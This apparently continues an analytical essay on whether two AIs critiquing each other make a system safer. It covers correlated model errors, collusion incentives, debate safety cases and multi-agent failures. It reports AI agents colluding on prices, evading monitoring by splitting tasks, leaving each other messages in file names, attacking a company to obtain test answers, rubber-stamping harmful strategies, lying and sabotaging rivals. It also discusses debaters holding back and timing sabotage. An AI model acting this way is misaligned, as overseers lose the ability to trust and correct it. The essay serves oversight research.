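| Accuracy if they settle 80% of disagreements correctly | 82.6% | 76.3% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is right | 84.5% | 75.3% |

An answer from X alone is right 70% of the time. If X's and Y's errors are independent, Y's agreement raises that to 84.5%, but with a correlation of 0.5 it adds only about five points. That correlation also halves the share of X's errors that Y disputes, from 70% to 35%.

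The correlated pair would still look better to a manager who counts deadlocks. Over 10,000 questions, disagreements fall from 4,200 to 2,100. If the AIs settle 90% of them, people have to review 210 disputes instead of 420. But the number of questions that both AIs get wrong rises from 900 to 1,950.

Open questions are less of a problem when both AIs are wrong, because they can be wrong in different ways and still have something to argue about. The risk on these questions also depends on how often their wrong answers match.

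### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Like the proposal, this method relies on disagreement to reveal faults. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

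In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

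Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all were right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one student tested for only one of these angles. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

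About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove unusual faults and leave the common ones. An argument between X and Y could have the same effect, because each can point out mistakes that only the other made. The better they argue, the larger the share of the remaining errors that both make.

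The experiment covered one short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method could be much less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method disputed this, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop the programs would do little to reduce common faults.

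In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AIs in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and had each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

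Using different programming languages hardly helped. The figures in Shape of Code imply that on nearly all of those 429 tests, at least two programs in each language failed. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for their students' common faults, but two AIs that read the same brief can easily misread it in the same way. The shop's owner could therefore ask X and Y to list what the brief leaves open before they design anything.

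Combining the programs still greatly reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times. So checking against a second or third system can help even when their errors are far from independent.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. A vote among three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model wrote all three programs.

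### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been picking at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

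More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models will often both be right by chance, so the researchers measured how much more alike the models were than their accuracy would explain. The basic version of the measure is

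(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. For X and Y, independent errors would give an agreement of 58%. If the observed figure is 79%, they score 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by using the probability that each model gave to every option, and by counting different wrong answers as disagreement.

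Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity scores were higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of the rise.

The proposal calls for two highly capable AIs of similar strength, and such a pair may share more of its mistakes than a weaker pair would. But strong AIs also make fewer mistakes. Suppose two weak AIs are each wrong 30% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, and two strong ones are each wrong 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.6. The weak pair is wrong together on 15.3% of questions and the strong pair on only 6.4%. The strong pair's errors are harder to notice, though, because each AI also makes 64% of the other's errors, compared with 51% in the weak pair.

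Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also generally give higher marks to models that make mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. Y may therefore find X's wrong answer convincing even if Y would not have given that answer itself.

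More AIs don't necessarily solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

For X and Y with a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives 1.3 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. However, some of the judges' errors may have been defensible readings, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagree about many of these sentences.

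*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Voting discards a correct answer that only one or two models give, but a good argument could still get it accepted if the model can cite the relevant article of law.

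Choosing among existing answers can't help when every model is wrong. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or about 5%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%, so pairwise correlations understate how often a whole group fails.

### Would AIs from different makers help?

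Singer and Garzino Demo expected differences in training data and architecture to protect best against shared errors. Two of the studies compared pairs of AIs from the same model family or provider with pairs from different ones. The last two columns of this table apply their correlations to AIs that are each wrong 30% of the time.

| Comparison | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both wrong, same family | Both wrong, different families |
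|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 | 16.6% | 14.5% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| Josef Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| Josef Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 17.4% | 17.0% |

Pairing AIs from different model families lowers the figure in every row, but by no more than about two percentage points. Every figure is still far above the 9% expected if errors were independent.

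Even this small benefit was unreliable in Gorbett and colleagues' own data. They tested 15 models on true and false claims, using two methods of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, both models in a pair accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With the other, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

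Accuracy explains much of that range. In the example of X and Y, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each AI's error rate from 30% to 25% reduces that share to 13%. A designer should therefore not accept a noticeably weaker partner just because another company made it.

A different company's name doesn't prove that the model is different either. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Testing a pair on questions with known answers is safer than relying on the makers' names.

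These comparisons only weakly test whether different training data helps. AI companies train on much of the same public text, so a pair from two companies may have been trained on the same mistaken sources. A pair trained on separate data might do much better, but it would be expensive to build, and each AI would have less text to learn from, which could make both less accurate.

The First Proof results looked more encouraging, perhaps because there are more ways to fail at research mathematics than at multiple-choice questions. But First Proof had only ten problems, too few to outweigh studies with thousands of questions.

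### Finding an error that both AIs make

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of these is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have made a shared error.

In one illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs of contradictory claims. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, and the contradiction exposes the error. In the other four they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent but wrong, and checking for contradictions misses the error. A better-trained model contradicts itself less often, so its remaining errors are harder to find this way.

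The researchers also trained a detector to rank claims that two models had both accepted by how likely they were to be false. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims and around 65% of the time on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector could help people decide which agreed answers to check, but it would still miss many errors.

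Evidence from outside the two models is more dependable. Lean can reject a proof that both AIs accept, and a stocktake can show that the shop's records are wrong. Such evidence also gives X and Y something new to argue about. If the owner tells them that the stocktake found 12 fewer coats than the records list, they no longer share the false assumption that the records are right.

### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

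Collusion differs from a shared mistake because at least one of the AIs could have raised the objection. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that designers can readily avoid collusion, even among superintelligent systems that nobody fully trusts. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites, which make it harder. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the proposal.

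| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Few AIs have to take part | Many AIs have to take part | There are only two |
| It works even if some AIs refuse | One refusal ruins it | One honest AI can ruin it |
| The AIs have similar histories and goals | Their histories and goals differ | This depends on the models and rewards |
| They can communicate freely | Information passes through few channels | They have to talk, but people can read what they write |
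| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others' | They have several rounds, and perhaps many questions |
| They all know these circumstances | They lack this knowledge | Designers can withhold some of it |

Drexler thinks the conditions in the middle column are practical and often useful for other reasons. Designers want several different systems to propose answers because this improves quality, and varied critics because each may notice something the others miss. They also limit communication between components to keep a large system manageable. He pictures an organisation in which some AIs propose plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and further AIs carry out the chosen ones and monitor the results.

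Adding critics makes it less likely that all of them will keep quiet about a fault. Suppose each critic has a 50% chance of keeping quiet and decides independently. One critic lets the fault through half the time, but five critics all keep quiet only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The critics need to differ for this to work, because five copies of one model might all keep quiet for the same reason, and the chance could stay close to 50%.

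The proposal has only one critic per answer, so it gets less of this protection than Drexler's organisation does. His list also points to three objections.

**X and Y may be copies of one model.** Copies have the same history, and each can predict the other's behaviour by considering what it would do itself, so limiting their conversation does less to prevent collusion. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* describes a related effect in a mathematical model of two competing sellers who take pricing advice from the same AI. If the AI's makers configure it to give very consistent output and retrain it on the sellers' results, it can shift towards high prices without either seller proposing anything to the other.

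**They may share a goal.** Designers can give X and Y opposing rewards, but training might leave both with the same unintended preference, such as one for plans that leave more decisions to AIs. Y would then have a reason to criticize such plans too gently, as Christiano worried a critic might. AIs from different makers are less likely to acquire exactly the same preference, but similar training methods could still give them similar ones.

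**The AIs may collude if they expect to meet again.** An AI that goes easy on its opponent today can expect a favour later, if both remember. Drexler proposes applying fixed models to a series of separate problems, so that each decision is a single move with no history. Designers can do this between questions by restarting both AIs, but not within a dialogue, where each AI has to remember what the other has said. Restarting also discards whatever the AIs have learned about the owner's business.

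Two similar AIs with a long shared history meet most of Drexler's conditions for collusion, so his argument gives little reason to trust such a pair, though these objections don't show that X and Y will collude. Two different AIs that meet once, with opposing rewards, are much closer to the case he has in mind.

### What would the AIs gain?

Whether the AIs can gain by colluding depends on how they are rewarded. In a constant-sum game, no agreement can make both AIs better off. Suppose the winner of a debate gets one point and the loser none, and Y has found a fault in X's plan. Y gains by staying silent only if it values something outside the game, such as seeing X's plan adopted, at more than one point.

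The AIs can also benefit from staying silent about each other's mistakes if finding them takes effort. Suppose a win is worth one point, each AI wins half the time, and carefully checking the other's work takes effort equivalent to losing 0.2 points. Each AI then averages 0.3 points if both check and 0.5 if neither does. The debate itself is still constant-sum, but the AIs now have a joint interest in doing less work.

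Now suppose X and Y regularly review each other's programs. Each earns points when its own program passes review and when it reports a fault in the other's.

| | Y keeps quiet | Y reports faults |
|---|---|---|
| X keeps quiet | 3 points each | X gets 0, Y gets 5 |
| X reports faults | X gets 5, Y gets 0 | 1 point each |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two AIs cooperate with each other by keeping quiet, which harms the owner, and betray each other by reporting faults. If they meet only once, each does better by reporting faults, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps quiet, and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports. Both therefore report, and the owner gets two honest reviews.

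Repetition can change this. Suppose each AI keeps quiet as long as the other does, but reports faults in every later round once the other has reported any. Let δ be the weight an AI gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. If X keeps quiet for good, its total is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If X reports now, it gets 5 points in this round and 1 in every later one, for a total of

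5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Silence is worth at least as much as betrayal when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.8, silence is worth 15 points and betrayal 9. At δ = 0.2, silence is worth 3.75 points and betrayal 5.25.

So collusion can last if the AIs care enough about later rounds, but it doesn't have to start. If each expects the other to report every fault, reporting is the best choice at any δ. The argument for lasting collusion also works only if neither AI knows which round will be the last. In a known last round, silence can't be repaid later, so both should report. Each then expects to be reported in that round whatever it does, so neither has a reason to keep quiet in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

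### Which game does the proposal set up?

Under the proposal, each AI looks for faults in what the other says, but the proposal doesn't specify the rewards, so it could set up any of these games. If a judge scores every exchange and one AI's gain is always the other's loss, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the AIs can't both gain by colluding within the game. If each AI earns points separately for its own work and for its criticism, they may face the repeated dilemma.

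The worst choice would be to reward the pair for reaching agreement or for rarely calling in a human, because X and Y would then both gain whenever Y accepted a bad plan. A company could create this incentive by accident if it trained the AIs on whether they finished a task without interrupting anyone.

A programmer who has Claude and Codex review each other's code sets no rewards, but can at least keep them from returning favours by starting a new session for each review.

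Rewards that prevent collusion can also make the answers worse. This may happen when the AIs have to win and so can't concede a good point. But if an AI can concede without penalty, it can also let a bad answer pass without being penalized. Designers could allow concessions without penalty, have a judge check some of the agreed answers, and penalize any AI that accepted a fault it should have caught.

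Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, explain why such penalties can have unexpected effects. In their model, a solver may give a good answer or a misleading one, and an auditor decides whether to check it. Checking has a cost. If the solver always behaves well, the auditor gains nothing by checking, but if the auditor stops checking, the solver gains by misleading people. The two balance when

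chance of a good answer = (catch reward − checking cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty),

chance of a check = gain from misleading / (reward for a good answer − penalty for a bad one).

In the second formula, the penalty is a negative number, so a harsher penalty makes the denominator larger. Suppose the solver gains 1 point by misleading people, and the difference between its reward and its penalty is 4 points. The auditor checks 25% of the answers. If designers increase the difference to 10 points, the auditor checks 10%. The chance of a good answer stays the same, because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. With a catch reward of 5, a checking cost of 1 and a false-alarm penalty of 1, that chance is 4/6, or 67%. Raising the catch reward to 11 increases it to 10/12, or 83%.

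In this model, rewarding the critic more for finding real faults makes answers more reliable, while punishing the solver more harshly only makes the critic check less. Real training doesn't settle neatly at this balance, and Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as the models learn. With a small Qwen model, their method reduced false or invented content on programming tests by up to 52%. They acknowledge that the solver and critic might also collude, which is one reason they set the two AIs' rewards together.

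### Pricing agents that keep prices high

The best evidence that language models can sustain this kind of cooperation comes from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; updated August 2026), two AIs each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. Each was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also an AI, and the two AIs could not communicate. After each round, each AI saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next decision.

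In the main experiment, with GPT-4, both prices quickly rose above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Prices were above this level under two slightly different sets of instructions, but they were higher when the instructions emphasised profit than when they pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales. With the emphasis on profit, the two firms' combined profits came close to what a monopolist owning both would have earned.

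The prices followed a pattern like the one in the repeated game. When one AI cut its price, the other tended to cut its own for several rounds, and when one raised its price, the other tended to follow. The AIs sometimes wrote warnings in their notes against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an AI's notes with one such warning. The AI then set substantially higher prices.

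Worry about price wars was probably only one of the causes, since just 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned them. But the main finding held when the two firms used different AIs, and also when they used GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* also weakens an older reason to doubt that pricing programs will collude. *Artificial Collusion* found that simpler programs, which learn by trial and error, learn to collude only over periods too long to matter to a firm, and only if competitors commit to the same algorithm. Language models are already trained, so they can reach high prices without a long learning period.

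AIs that can talk may coordinate openly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel in a simulated auction to agree on minimum prices. Nobody had told them to collude, although their instructions strongly emphasised profit. Using models from different developers does not seem to be enough to prevent collusion. Outside simulated markets, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another in July 2026, although they were meant to be isolated.

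Pricing differs from adversarial dialogue because two firms can both profit at their customers' expense, so their game is not constant-sum, and the AIs were told to pursue that profit. X and Y are told to criticise each other, and with opposing rewards they would have no similar profit to share. The experiments are therefore a reason to worry about collusion in the repeated review game, but they are not evidence that two AIs in a well-designed debate would collude.

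They also fit Drexler's conditions quite well. The markets had few participants, who met hundreds of times and could see each other's prices. Cutting communication was not enough to keep prices competitive, so a designer who worries about collusion should also limit how often the same two AIs meet and what they remember. This is a drawback for the shop's owner, who may want X and Y to know the business well. One compromise is to let both AIs keep the shop's records and past decisions, but no record of how either treated the other.

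## Would capability gained this way be safer?

Even if the designers choose two different AIs, give them no chance to trade favours and reward them for finding real faults, whether the result is safer depends on how the developer would otherwise have gained the same ability. It could train one larger model, or let a model improve itself by setting its own tasks, grading its own work or rewriting its own code. It could also have people and AIs do AI research together, which Weston and Foerster call co-improvement.

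Weston and Foerster think co-improvement, in which people and AIs do AI research together, would be faster and safer than self-improvement. Past breakthroughs in AI needed a combination of new data and new methods, which researchers found only after many dead ends. People and AIs are currently good at different things, so a mixed team should find the next breakthrough sooner. It should also be safer, because people can steer the research at every step, whereas an AI told to "solve AI" by itself may pursue that goal without regard for human needs. Weston and Foerster want developers to train and test AIs as research partners, on skills such as choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors.

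They report no experiments, and their argument about speed may not hold for long, because they expect AIs to overtake people in more and more areas. Once people add little to the research, waiting for them only slows it down. They also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. People would have had more chances to guide its development by then, but the concern about self-improving AI would remain.

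| Route | What can expose a mistake | When people can step in |
|---|---|---|
| One larger model | Tests of the finished model | Before release |
| A model that improves itself | Its own grading and any outside tests | Between rounds, if someone stops it |
| People and AIs together | Both the people and the AIs | At every step |
| Two AIs that argue | The other AI | When they deadlock |

The proposal has more checks than self-improvement and fewer than co-improvement. How close it is to self-improvement also depends on whether the AIs learn from their arguments. Weston and Foerster warn about self-improvement and count self-play as a kind of it, so their warning covers training X and Y against each other. If X and Y only argue about a shop's software, the models stay the same and the owner can stop after any answer.

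The comparison with one larger model is less clear. If two modest AIs could match a much stronger one by arguing, people might prefer the pair, because each AI would be easier to test and less able to deceive them. But arguing has mostly produced gains of a few percentage points, so a pair will rarely replace a much stronger model.

### Four reasons to expect safety

X and Y have to write out their objections, so people can read them, whereas a single model doesn't have to explain its reasoning. But the transcript may leave out some of each AI's reasoning. In Google DeepMind's experiment, both the solver and the critic could reason privately before writing.

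Developers can also read the private reasoning if they keep it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents left one another messages in file names, and one cited "peers doing it" in its reasoning as grounds to continue. The reasoning was revealing, but OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests. Anderson also warns that training agents to cooperate within tight limits on words and turns may make their messages harder for people to understand. Word limits on a critic could have the same effect.

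A second reason for confidence is that each AI checks the other, but a check for correctness can miss a bad goal. Suppose X designs stock software that prevents a shop from selling the same coat twice but also routes every purchasing decision through X. Y does its job by testing for double sales and finds none, yet the shop now depends on X for its purchasing.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A team of AIs was building a news recommender from a set of articles in which misinformation attracted more views. One agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced ranking, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers in these teams tended to run the existing tests and approve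 whatever passed.

People also make the final decision, but only on disputes that reach them. In the AI consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. The others ignored these objectors and then stopped writing to them. A pair has an advantage here because X cannot leave Y out if nothing goes ahead without Y's reply.

Narrowing a dispute to one small question can hide the question's purpose. Anderson describes hackers who got an espionage campaign past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. A person who settles one narrow deadlock may likewise approve a step without seeing the plan it belongs to, so they should be told the purpose of the whole project along with the disputed point.

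Finally, progress waits until the AIs agree or a person decides. Suppose each step of a project takes X and Y ten minutes, 4% of steps end in deadlock, and a person takes five hours to answer. The average step then takes

10 + 0.04 × 300 = 22 minutes.

A competitor that settles deadlocks by tossing a coin needs only ten minutes and finishes more than twice as many steps. Working on other tasks during the wait would narrow the gap, unless each step depends on the one before. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that current institutions rely on human-speed oversight, and predicts that some will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper.

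### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. The company keeps the AI in a data centre with no outside connection and sends it a question. The AI works for, say, twelve hours and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the AI will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

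The argument makes four claims, and none of them has full support yet.

| Claim | Support so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is good at the debate game | Debate training has raised a solver's accuracy and kept it up | Whether an AI is holding back |
| Good play implies honesty | Proofs for some kinds of argument, and mixed results with weaker judges | How many questions the proofs cover, and how biased judges are |
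| Honesty lasts in use | A theoretical argument for continued training | Whether a company would debate every answer |
| The setting tolerates some errors | Plausible for an isolated research system | Errors that an AI saves up, and settings where one error is a disaster |

To check the first claim, developers can watch whether the rewards level off. But rewards also level off when training gets stuck on a poor strategy, or when an AI holds back good arguments. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. As one test, they suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater keeps earning about the same reward, it probably was not holding back.

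Buhl and colleagues use "honesty" to mean giving correct answers, which is narrower than the everyday sense. A paper could contain only true statements and still mislead by what it emphasises. To link good play to correct answers, they imagine a process too large to run, in which a judge considers every possible argument and counterargument. A real debate follows only one line of argument from that process. The second claim therefore holds only if the debate reaches the same answer as the full process and that answer is correct.

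Obfuscated arguments threaten the link between the debate and the full process. Prover-estimator debate now offers a proof for questions with stable arguments, but it does not stop X from using a word in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere. Cross-examination catches this, and Buhl and colleagues hope someone can combine the two methods. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests another combination, in which the debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the less precise ones.

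Whether the full process would give correct answers depends on the human judges. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but the AIs would learn to exploit a consistent bias. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

The third claim depends on continuous training. Every answer and action is debated, and the company regularly retrains the AI on the results. This is far more than the proposal asks for, since X and Y would call in a judge only at a deadlock. It also goes beyond the DeepMind method, which keeps only the solver's first answer once training ends.

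For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues ask how much damage the AI could do before retraining corrects it. If its worst possible decision costs £200 and it is retrained every 50 decisions, it can cost at most £10,000 between retrainings. They assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the AI can get away with in one run.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 0.1% of all actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If the bad actions are independent, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But an AI that means to do harm could take ten bad actions in one run and none in the next nine, which keeps the average at 0.1% and sabotages one run in ten. So a low average error rate is not enough, and the company would also have to show that the AI cannot choose when to make its errors.

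As a final check, the company debates the finished paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. This gives some protection. If the results are independent, a false paper with a 10% chance of passing each debate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five. But a paper that exploits a bias shared by all the judges could pass every time.

The last two claims fail where a single error could be catastrophic, because retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems, used under careful conditions, could do research that makes later ones safe. They also suggest having the AI propose many actions and holding a debate about them before it takes any.

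*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify systems they have already built. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies the training, the setting and the checks during use. But it works through only one danger in detail, false research papers, and leaves malicious code and the AI's escape from the data centre to similar arguments that nobody has written out.

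### When good behaviour does not carry over to a team

All four claims concern an AI that learned to behave well in debates. Experiments show that a model that behaves well alone can behave worse in a group. Shen and colleagues gave single AIs and teams of the same model twelve tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals than single AIs did, but worse on the ethical ones. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single AIs' proposals 0.72.

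With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task but stayed the same on the news recommender. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In its main task, AIs wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

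Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single AI's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than five for two weaker models. But on the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable its members are or how it behaves on another task.

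Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another AI read the transcripts and recorded whether anyone had tested the whole program, had noticed that it would harm patients, and had tried to fix it. Single AIs scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only four points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

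The researchers tried several remedies. A group chat helped the two strongest models somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought every model back to the level of a single AI on the sepsis task, and brought all but Opus 4.6 close to that level on the news recommender.

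Unlike X and Y, the agents in these teams were cooperating on separate pieces of a program, and nobody rewarded them for finding faults. X and Y would each see the whole design, which should leave fewer gaps between their duties. The agents also had to choose between patients and money, a choice the proposal leaves to a person. But the safety reviewers had a job much like Y's, and their failure suggests that telling an AI to look for problems isn't enough.

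Appointing one AI as safety lead partly undermines the pair's equal strength, because a lead that can change any file can overrule its peer. An alternative is to make both AIs responsible for the whole design and let either one raise a safety concern with a person. No one has tested this.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. When each researcher had their own Claude Opus 5 agent and the agents could message each other, they achieved 30% of the best possible result. A single Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64%. As the teams grew, fewer of the agents did anything.

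Even useful messages often came too late. In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. The researchers then reran the failed attempts. With no changes, 30% to 46% succeeded, compared with 62% to 73% when the software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. Restricting orders to a lead agent made almost no difference in this setting, so it doesn't solve the problem in general.

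X and Y serve the same owner, so they have less to compete over than the agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested, but the remedy still applies to them. Software can stop X from acting until it has answered Y's latest objection, which is more reliable than asking X to take Y seriously.

### One AI or several?

The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentrated power is the greatest risk, so his case for having many AIs has little to do with teamwork. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, he contrasts a single, perfectly designed superintelligence with a world in which almost everyone has powerful AI and people's abilities check one another. He thinks history favours the second. Craig Kaplan's view is closer to the proposal. He claims on the podcast *Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague* that many AIs working under shared rules and mutual checks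 can be both more capable and safer than one opaque model.

Naam's argument supports competition between independent owners. If one company runs both X and Y, it has as much power as it would with one AI. Drexler's argument, that designers can make collusion a losing strategy, applies more directly to a pair with one owner.

Anderson is more doubtful. A group can have dangerous abilities that no member has, and whatever misleads one agent may mislead them all, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family. Conflict between agents can also be dangerous. In one Anthropic experiment, agents with orders to convert the same software into different programming languages tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training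 the model to do business and to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared in a later model trained without those elements.

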